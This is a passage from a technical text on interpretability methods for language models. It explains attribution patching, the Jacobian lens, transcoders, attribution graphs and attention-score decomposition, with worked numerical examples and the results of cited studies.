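*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that the change to the feature must also correspond to a meaningful change in the model's activations. It recommends treating large attributions as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation.

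### Choosing a replacement value

The formula needs a value to compare the feature's activation with, and there are three common choices.

| Replacement | First-order attribution | Change it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $f_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x y)$ | Removing the feature |
| Average | $(f_i - \bar f_i)\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x y)$ | Setting it to its usual level |
| Second prompt | $(f_i - f_i^{*})\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x y)$ | Setting it to its level on a related prompt |

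A feature that is active at about 10 on every prompt can have a large attribution relative to zero, but its attribution relative to the average is close to zero. An inactive feature can also have a nonzero attribution relative to the average. If a feature is usually active at 3 but is off on this prompt, its attribution is 0 relative to zero and $-3\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x y)$ relative to the average.

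Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the average but simplify the calculation by ignoring the SAE's encoder. They project the whole activation vector onto the feature's decoder direction and compare the projection with its average over many prompts. They also explain a whole completion instead of a single token by taking the gradient of the model's loss on that completion. To isolate a behaviour, they sample completions with and without it from the same prompt and subtract the attributions for the one without it from those for the one with it, much as a logit difference compares two tokens.

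The version with a second prompt is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda describes in *Attribution Patching* (2023). It approximates activation patching. Take the prompt about John and Mary, where the right answer is "Mary", and make a second prompt by changing "John gave the bag to" to "Mary gave the bag to", so that the right answer becomes "John". Activation patching copies one activation from the first prompt's run into the second's and measures how far the logit difference moves towards "Mary". Attribution patching estimates this movement as

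$$(a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{second}}) \cdot \nabla_a y,$$

where $a$ can be any activation, such as a head's output, and the gradient comes from the run on the second prompt, because that is the run we would be modifying. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes, the zero version is the same technique with 0 in place of the value from another prompt.

The second prompt acts as a control. Both prompts are in English, call for a name, and mention the same two people. Any feature that tracks only these facts should have about the same activation in both runs, so its attribution is about zero, however much the prediction depends on it. The method therefore explains only what makes the difference between the two prompts.

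If a feature is active at several positions, its total attribution is the sum over positions. To average over prompts, we multiply activation by slope on each prompt before taking the average. Suppose a feature is active at 10 on one prompt in ten, where the slope is 2, and both numbers are 0 on the others. The average attribution is 2, but the average activation times the average slope is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Guo and colleagues call the difference a covariance term, and it was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the features they studied.

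### One backward pass for every feature

To measure ablation effects exactly, we have to run the later layers again for each feature. This takes too much compute for the SAE that Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use, which has 2 million features. The first-order estimate avoids these repeated runs because $\nabla_x y$ doesn't depend on the feature. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the derivatives of one output number with respect to every activation in the network in a single backward pass. After that, the estimate for each feature takes only one dot product.

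Nanda calculates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs of the model. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which use about as much compute as four runs, or about 30,000 times less. This makes it feasible to test even the connections between components. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the importance of every such connection this way and prune the least important ones.

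Each backward pass covers only one output, so a different pair of tokens needs another pass. We can sum attributions over all the features or heads of one layer, but not across layers, because an early feature's attribution already includes its effect through later layers. In the first section's example, a later layer adds half of the total it reads. Feature A's attribution is 4.5 and that of everything else before the layer is 3, which add up to the logit of 7.5. These attributions already include the 2.5 that the layer adds, so adding the attribution of the layer's own output would count that 2.5 twice.

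Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which can then be tested, for example by running real activation patching on the components with the highest estimates. An estimate that is too high only leads to an extra check, but one that is wrongly near zero can mean that an important component is never checked. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that produce such false negatives.

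### An example in which three measures differ

Suppose a feature sets a quantity $x$ to 2, and the logit is

$$y = x + 2\max(0,\, x - 1).$$

The first term goes straight to the logit. The second is the output of a later neuron, which is inactive until $x$ exceeds 1.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| First-order attribution | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Ablation effect | 4 − 0 | 4 |

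Direct attribution leaves out the neuron. First-order attribution includes it but uses the slope at $x = 2$, which is 3, for the whole distance down to 0. The slope is 3 only between 1 and 2, and below that it is 1. The average slope over the whole distance is 2, which gives the ablation effect of 4.

The first-order attribution of 6 is also larger than the logit, which is 4. Near $x = 2$ the logit equals $3x - 2$. The feature gets the $3x$, and the −2 comes from the neuron's threshold, a constant that belongs to no feature. If we want the terms to add up to the logit, we have to list such constants separately.

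The replacement value matters here too. If the feature's average is 1.5, replacing 2 with 1.5 lowers the logit from 4 to 2.5. The first-order estimate of this drop is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is exact because the neuron stays active throughout.

The estimate also depends on the value of $x$ at which we take the slope. Suppose we use attribution patching, and $x$ is 0 on the prompt we modify and 2 on the other prompt. The slope at 0 is 1, so we would estimate that the logit increases by 2, when it actually increases by 4. If the logit consisted only of the neuron's term, we would estimate an increase of 0 when the actual increase is 2, so we would miss the feature.

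### Differentiating through the normalisation

So far we have held the final normalisation scale fixed. An ordinary backward pass does not, and this changes the attributions even at the last layer. In the two-feature example of the previous section, the activations were 3 and 4, the state was (3, 4) with length 5, the readout direction was (2, 1) and the logit was 2. With the scale free to change, the gradient is

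$$\nabla_x \frac{x \cdot r}{\lVert x \rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\left(r - (r \cdot \hat x)\,\hat x\right),$$

where $\hat x = x / \lVert x \rVert$ is the state rescaled to length 1, here (0.6, 0.8). The subtraction removes the part of the readout direction that points along the state. Since $r \cdot \hat x = 2$, the gradient is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) / 5 = (0.16, −0.12). Multiplying by the activations gives 0.48 and −0.48. *Observable Propagation* (2023) gives the corresponding formula for LayerNorm, which has one more projection because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.

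| | Share with scale fixed | First-order attribution with scale free | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 1.2 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Second feature | 0.8 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The middle column sums to zero because rescaling the whole state leaves the logit unchanged. If we raise both activations by 1%, the state becomes 1% longer, the model divides by a number 1% larger, and the logit is still 2. To first order, this changes the logit by 1% of the sum of the attributions, so the sum must be zero. The same holds for any number of features in the final state, if we also count the SAE's bias and error. At earlier layers the sum can differ from zero, because the outputs that later layers add don't grow in proportion to the earlier state.

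The second feature's negative attribution correctly describes the effect of small changes. If we gradually reduce the feature's activation from 4, the logit first rises, peaking at about 2.24 when the activation is 1.5, then falls back to 2 as the activation reaches zero. The ablation effect is zero because the rise and the fall cancel.

Real models add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance $V$ of the state before dividing, to avoid division by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that only a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + V)$ of the total attribution then remains after the step back through LayerNorm. *LibraGrad* (2024) shows that averaging gradients along a line from zero to the full state doesn't help, for any fixed number of steps. Every point on that line is a rescaled copy of the same state, so the total attribution is close to zero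 at each point.

Letting the scale vary subtracts $f_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat x)(r \cdot \hat x)/\lVert x \rVert$ from each feature's share of the logit. This term is small if the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the state, as two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space usually are. The term is largest when we attribute to the whole state, where it cancels the entire logit.

Nanda encountered this problem on GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching worked well for the outputs of single heads but badly for the whole residual stream. The researchers had expected it to be nearly perfect close to the final layer, where almost everything is linear, and traced the failure to LayerNorm. Nanda and Ali et al. both suggest treating the scale as a constant in the backward pass, which restores the shares of 1.2 and 0.8 in the two-feature example. Nanda considers this justified if the model doesn't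 use normalisation to compute anything important, but the entropy neurons described earlier do use it this way.

### What could move the output and what does

The dot product $d_i \cdot \nabla_x y$ is defined for every feature, active or not. It is the slope of the output with respect to the feature, so it indicates which features could move the output if a little of them were added. The attribution multiplies this slope by the feature's activation, or by the activation's distance from the replacement value, to estimate how much the feature moves the output on this prompt. Suppose one feature has a slope of 5 and an activation of 0, and another has a slope of 0.5 and an activation of 4. The first is the better choice for steering the model, but its attribution relative to zero is 0, compared with 2 for the second.

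The two rankings can differ greatly because nearly all features are inactive at any one time. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend gradients for finding features that can steer a model towards a given completion, and attributions for finding the features that caused it. For the second purpose, they suggest using completions that the model itself produced, because text written by someone else may have no cause in the model.

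Neither number is the same as a correlation between a feature's activation and the output. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two quantities are always equal but the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first quantity gives a slope of 1, yet changing the first alone has no effect. No amount of ordinary data could reveal this, since the two are equal in all of it, but the gradient with respect to the first quantity is zero. In the models they tested, slopes fitted across prompts were far too large. For features that a statistical test had linked to the output, the gradient along the feature's direction was typically 3% to 5% of the fitted slope.

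### The Jacobian lens

The gradient in the attribution formula belongs to one prompt. The Jacobian lens, which the first section mentioned as a successor to the logit lens, replaces it with an average over many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define for each layer $l$ the matrix

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right].$$

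Here $h_{l,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same or a later position $t'$. The average is over positions and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. Multiplying a state by $J_l$, then applying the final normalisation and unembedding, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones. The $J_l$ lens applies the real normalisation after the linear map, so it avoids the cancellation in the two-feature example, although the normalisations inside the intermediate layers are still part of $J_l$.

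According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how it is using the concept at that moment, and averaging over prompts isolates the disposition. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". A per-prompt attribution of the next token's logit would have measured what contributed to "edly", and the arithmetic presumably contributed little.

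The Jacobian lens directions also have causal effects. On prompts that require several steps of reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for an unspoken intermediate concept. This changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the direction that the logit lens or the tuned lens (which trains a map for each layer to match the model's final predictions) gives for the same concept. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but they regard this as a merit because they didn't design it for that.

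A fixed matrix can't represent effects that depend on context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They write the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 as a product,

$$\lVert J_l\, v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the response remains after averaging over later token positions and over contexts. If a push raises a logit by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the lens gives it no weight on that logit, even though its first-order effect on any single prompt has size 3.

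The map also depends on the texts used to fit it. He et al. fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text for the open-weight model Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for the same hidden state on every prompt tested, whereas lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. The language of the top token is therefore poor evidence of the language in which a model "thinks". A per-prompt gradient doesn't require a fitting corpus, but we have to compute it again for every prompt and every output we want to explain.

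## Making the network linear by holding attention and normalisation fixed

Direct logit attribution treats the last normalisation scale as a constant. We can do the same with every other nonlinear step by running the model on one prompt, recording the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input, and holding these numbers fixed. Only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices remain, so the logit becomes a sum over paths through the network.

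### Recording the nonlinear steps

If we leave out the learned constants of the normalisation, an attention head writes

$$\sum_p \alpha_p\, W_{OV}\, \frac{x_p}{\sigma_p}$$

into the stream. Here $x_p$ is the residual stream at position $p$, $\sigma_p$ its normalisation scale, $\alpha_p$ the head's attention weight on that position, and $W_{OV}$ the product of the matrices with which the head reads and writes. With $\alpha_p$ and $\sigma_p$ fixed, the output is linear in $x_p$.

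A neuron takes a weighted sum $u$ of the normalised stream's entries and outputs $g(u)$. We can write this output as $u$ times a gate, $g(u)/u$, and fix the gate. This differs from taking a gradient, which uses the slope of $g$. In GPT-2, $g$ is a smooth function called GELU. At $u = 1$, its output is 0.84, so the gate is also 0.84, but the slope is 1.08. Fixing the gate lets us divide the neuron's actual output among its inputs, while the slope approximates how the output responds to a small change in $u$. For a ReLU neuron, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, the gate and slope are equal.

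Nguyễn (2024), in *Logit Prisms*, applied this method to Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, with the prompt "The capital city of France is". The attention layer in block 15 favoured "Paris" over other capitals, mainly through one head that read from the token "France". Splitting the residual stream at that token showed that its embedding contributed most. Since every step from the embedding to the logits is a fixed matrix, the steps combine into a single matrix. Nguyễn applied this matrix to the embeddings of eight other countries, and it mapped them to their own capitals. So a linear map recorded on one prompt can carry over to other inputs, although its attention weight still comes from the France prompt.

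### Transcoders

Fixing the gates still gives an attribution in terms of the model's own neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. SAE features are easier to interpret, but a feature before an MLP layer affects features after it through thousands of neurons, whose gates change from prompt to prompt.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid the neurons by training a substitute for the layer. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder reads the MLP layer's input and predicts its output:

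$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

As with an SAE, training keeps most features inactive on any one input. Besides its decoder direction $d_i$, each feature has an encoder direction $v_i$, along which it reads. At a single position, feature $s$ in an earlier layer contributes

$$f_s\,(d_s \cdot v_t)$$

to the input of feature $t$ in a later layer. The activation $f_s$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights. This lets us describe a connection once for all prompts. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder direction by every token embedding in GPT-2 Small. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently detects Polish and similar surnames.

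Raters who didn't know which features were which found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so using transcoders instead of SAEs doesn't seem to make features harder to interpret.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, combined transcoders with SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs. With attention weights fixed, every connection between active features is linear. They prove that any node's activation equals the sum of the attributions from the nodes that have no inputs, which are the embeddings and the SAE errors.

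Even when contributions sum exactly to a feature's activation, a single contribution can be much larger than the total. Ge and colleagues studied a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets, using a string with one pair of brackets nested in another. Just after the inner pair closed, an opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the activation, and a negative contribution from a closing-bracket feature cancelled most of the excess.

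### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the best-known version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. The predicted output of MLP layer $\ell$ is the sum of what all features at or before that layer write to it.

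Cross-layer features shorten the explanations. When the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders has a chain of seven Copenhagen features that activate one another in successive layers. With cross-layer features, the chain collapses into features in layer 1. On a similar prompt, the average path from input to logit had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. However, the original model may amplify the concept step by step, or pass it back and forth between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features, and the shorter graph would not show this.

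If we replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction, we get a full replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its top next-token prediction matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. To exclude easy prompts, the test used only those where the original model was right with less than 80% confidence. Errors compound because each layer receives an input distorted by earlier errors. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same substitution to an image generator and reports that replacing all 32 MLPs preserved the composition and style of the images but altered textures, small objects and sharp edges.

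A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the error term, which is the difference between the true and predicted MLP output. They also fix attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. Every activation and logit then matches the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

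The local replacement model can be drawn as a graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} v_t \cdot \left(J_\ell\, d_s^{\,\ell}\right),$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction in which $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ is the matrix that carries a vector from there to the place where $t$ reads. $J_\ell$ is a sum over paths. At each layer a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and the head's $W_{OV}$. Paths don't go through MLP layers, because the features have replaced them. For an edge into a logit, the readout direction takes the place of $v_t$.

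To see why the incoming edges add up exactly, start from the stream where $t$ reads. It is a sum of embeddings, MLP outputs and attention outputs. Each MLP output is a sum of features' contributions and an error. Each attention output is a fixed linear function of the stream in earlier layers, which we can split in the same way, and so on back to the first layer. In the end, the stream is a sum of terms that each come from one embedding, one feature or one error. Taking the dot product with $v_t$ turns each term into an edge, so apart from constant biases

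$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$.

The only nonlinear step left is the feature's own threshold. The feature outputs its input $h_t$ unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the incoming edges are 2.4, 0.5, 0.7 and −0.8. They sum to 2.8, which is above the threshold, so the activation is 2.8. If we remove the source of the 2.4 edge, the input falls to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by the full 2.8 rather than by 2.4.

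The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and these feed features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

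### How much of a graph the features explain

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

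Two scores measure how much the errors matter. Both depend on each node's influence, which is calculated by taking the absolute value of every edge, scaling the edges into each node to sum to 1, multiplying the edges along each path to the logits, and adding up the products. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to errors. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from something other than errors. On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Graphs with too many nodes to read are pruned by influence, and removing about nine tenths of the nodes typically lowers completeness by only 20%.

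Influence discards signs, so it isn't a share of the logit, and two large edges that cancel still count as two strong influences. The scores also depend on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs, and the one with the worst reconstruction came second on replacement score. This is probably because it had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring design, so there were more paths for influence to bypass the errors.

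A graph with small errors can still describe the wrong mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 open-source transcoders and found that some features closely copy a single neuron of the original model, in both encoder and decoder directions. In late layers, these features typically account for over half of all feature activations. They recur when the transcoder is retrained from a different random initialisation, and their derivatives match those of the original MLP layer. The remaining features vary between training runs, and their derivatives match the layer's poorly.

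Shabalin and Piotrowski also disagree with Ameisen and colleagues about neurons. The earlier study found that keeping only the most active neurons worked worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but then trained one extra matrix to correct each layer's output. With this correction, the most active neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Part of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases, which often have a dedicated transcoder feature but almost never a dedicated neuron.

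### Checking graphs in the original model

An exact sum in the local replacement model doesn't guarantee that the original model works the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs by changing features in the original model. They compute what the MLP outputs would be with a feature's activation changed and insert these outputs over a range of layers. They then run the later layers normally, except that attention weights stay at their recorded values.

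The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. This fits the graph well, but reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

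Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests:

- On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured how much the output distribution changed. A feature's influence predicted this better than its direct edge to the logit, and both did better than its activation.
- They compared the influence of one feature on another with the change in the second when they removed the first. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72.
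- They made the same small changes in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in size, possibly because only the original recomputes its normalisation scales.

The 0.72 and the successful case studies are weaker evidence than they look. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, with attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is nearly certain to match the graph, because the same weights determine both. A real test has to check whether the second feature then affects a third one as predicted. In the case studies, they also changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often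 had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### What fixed attention hides

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, showing that the model copied the name. It doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

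A small example shows how this affects the shares. Suppose a head can attend to two positions and gives them scores of 2 and 0. A softmax, which also turns logits into probabilities, turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. At the first position, a "Sally" feature would add 5 to the logit if the head gave that position full weight. Another feature there, which marks the word as an aunt's name, supplies the whole score of 2, but the head copies nothing from it. The second position adds nothing to the logit.

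| | Share with attention fixed | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Sally" feature | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Aunt's-name feature | 0 | 1.90 |

Without the aunt's-name feature, both scores are 0, the head divides its attention equally, and its contribution falls from 4.40 to 2.50. This feature's fixed-attention share is zero because it affects only the attention weight.

In multiple-choice questions, nearly everything of interest can be in the attention weights. When a model is asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the prompt. The graph doesn't show how the model selected 1945. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as essentially useless in many such cases. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these graphs, still freezes attention and lists attention attribution as an important next step.

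### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Although the softmax is nonlinear, the score that goes into it has a simple form. A head's score for attending from position $q$ (the query) to position $k$ (the key) is

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If we write both states as sums of features and multiply out, we get

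$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{\,q} f_j^{\,k} \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. Ge and colleagues used this expansion in 2024, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) connected it to attribution graphs.

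Kamath and colleagues had to find out which heads carry each edge. An edge between distant layers can follow many paths, each through a different sequence of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so that each edge crosses a single attention layer and its attention part splits into one term per head. However, edges through MLP layers are then gradient attributions again and no longer linear.

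In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt have high attention scores partly because they tend to attend to any name and partly because they respond specifically to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where it enters the attention scores of 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. The researchers suspect that the other heads otherwise compensate by attending to the name.

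Another example shows that a graph can have the right features and still miss the difference between two prompts. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features at "banana" feed the features that determine the answer, and the differences between these inputs don't explain why the answers differ. The prompts differ in which attention heads attend to "banana". Some heads do so when the colour fits, because banana features and yellow features together raise their score, while others do so when it doesn't fit. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the query input of these heads in the yellow prompt, the answer flipped to "No".

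The pairs explain an attention score but not the resulting weight, because the softmax computes each weight from the scores at every position. A head may attend to one word mainly because its scores for the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that determined the weights.

There may also be too many heads to inspect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further so that most attention connections disappear. In one example, five heads then accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Another approach replaces the attention layers, just as transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with thousands of rarely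 active units that each write along a single direction. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, now generates graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that contain both these units and transcoder features.

### DePass and UNPACK

Two recent methods keep the original neurons instead of using a transcoder or SAE, and divide each neuron's output among the parts of the residual stream that supplied its input. The output can be divided in more than one way. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the stream into parts, for instance one per input token, and carries each part forward through the layers with attention and normalisation fixed. For each neuron, it applies a softmax to the parts' contributions to the input and divides the output in the resulting proportions.

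*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which works backwards from the logit. It divides a neuron's credit in proportion to the signed contributions to that neuron. The sum of these contributions is close to zero when positive and negative ones nearly cancel, so UNPACK never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose three parts contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a ReLU neuron, whose output of 2 feeds directly into the logit. The table gives each part's share, rounded to two decimal places.

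| Part's input to the neuron | Fixed gate | DePass | UNPACK | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.01 | −0.83 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 1 |

The fixed gate and DePass both produce shares that add up to exactly 2, the neuron's output, but they give each part a different share. DePass gives a small positive share to the part that opposed the neuron. UNPACK's shares have the right signs but don't add up to 2. An exact sum is therefore weak evidence that the individual shares are right.

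Hong and colleagues tested DePass by masking the input tokens with the highest shares and running the model again. In Llama-2-13B, this lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking the tokens that gradient-based or attention-based methods ranked highest. They also gave models a question with false information and masked the tokens that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthfulness. On one dataset, the false information reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 58% to 10%. DePass masking raised it to 43%, and an earlier masking method raised it to 26%. On a second dataset, the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models.

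UNPACK also traces credit through attention scores, giving a third of each head's credit to whatever built the query, a third to whatever built the key and a third to whatever built the value, the vector the head copies. Chen and colleagues compared the resulting routes with the known mechanism for prompts like the one about John and Mary. Earlier patching experiments in GPT-2 Small had shown that some heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy the answer. UNPACK found a suppressing head on the query side in all of its traces, with a median rank of 1. The median rank was 10 on the key side, where the patching experiments had found no such link.

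The largest test is of UNPACK's interaction scores, which estimate how strongly one component affects later layers. For a later head, the score measures how much the component's contribution to the attention scores varies between positions, because adding the same amount at every position would leave the softmax unchanged. For a later MLP layer, the score is the length of the vector that the component contributes to the neurons' inputs. Chen and colleagues subtracted a component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. They tested 56 to 156 components in each of five Pythia models, a family of open models for research. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the score and how much prediction worsened, computed within each layer and then averaged.

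| Parameters | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410 million | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high at every size, but they are not enough to show that shares of a logit predict ablation effects. The scores have no sign and sum over all later layers, and the damage is averaged over many texts. UNPACK also computes the scores before it passes any credit backwards, so the test does not cover the credit of whole paths.

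Chen and colleagues found a clear mismatch between credit and causal effect. Heads in the first layer received high credit on the name prompts, but they received just as much on control prompts where no name repeats. The heads that patching had identified mostly dropped out of the traces on the control prompts. The first-layer heads seem to act like a constant bias, which only the comparison with control prompts revealed.

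### When an ablation changes the constants

All these sums describe the recorded run. They also predict the effect of an ablation exactly if the attention weights, normalisation scales and gates keep their recorded values, but an ablation may change any of them. Suppose it changes a value from $v$ to $v'$ and the weight that multiplies it from $w$ to $w'$. Then the product changes by

$$w'v' - wv = w\,(v' - v) + (w' - w)\,v'.$$

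The linearised model gives only the first term. In the Aunt Sally example, removing the aunt's-name feature leaves $v$ at 5 and lowers $w$ from 0.88 to 0.5, so the whole effect is in the second term. The correction for the normalisation scale in the second section has the same form, with $w = 1/\sigma$. In a transcoder graph, features can also cross their thresholds and switch on or off.

Experiments differ in how much of the second term they measure. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed even in the original model, so their tests can't detect errors from changed attention weights. Chen and colleagues let all later layers recompute, so their ablations are a harder test in this respect. Ge and colleagues see an advantage in evaluating a graph without any ablation, because other heads then can't compensate for a missing part. Excluding this compensation is reasonable when measuring a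 feature's share, but it is part of the difference the feature makes.

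## What first-order attribution omits, one nonlinearity at a time

First-order attribution treats the rest of the network as linear around the model's original activations. Any curve or corner in the later layers makes the estimate wrong, and Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to these layers rather than to the component that changes. Each kind of error can be reproduced with one or two inputs and a single nonlinear function. In the examples below, removing an input means setting it to 0, and an input's attribution is its value times the slope of the output with respect to that input.

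### Saturation

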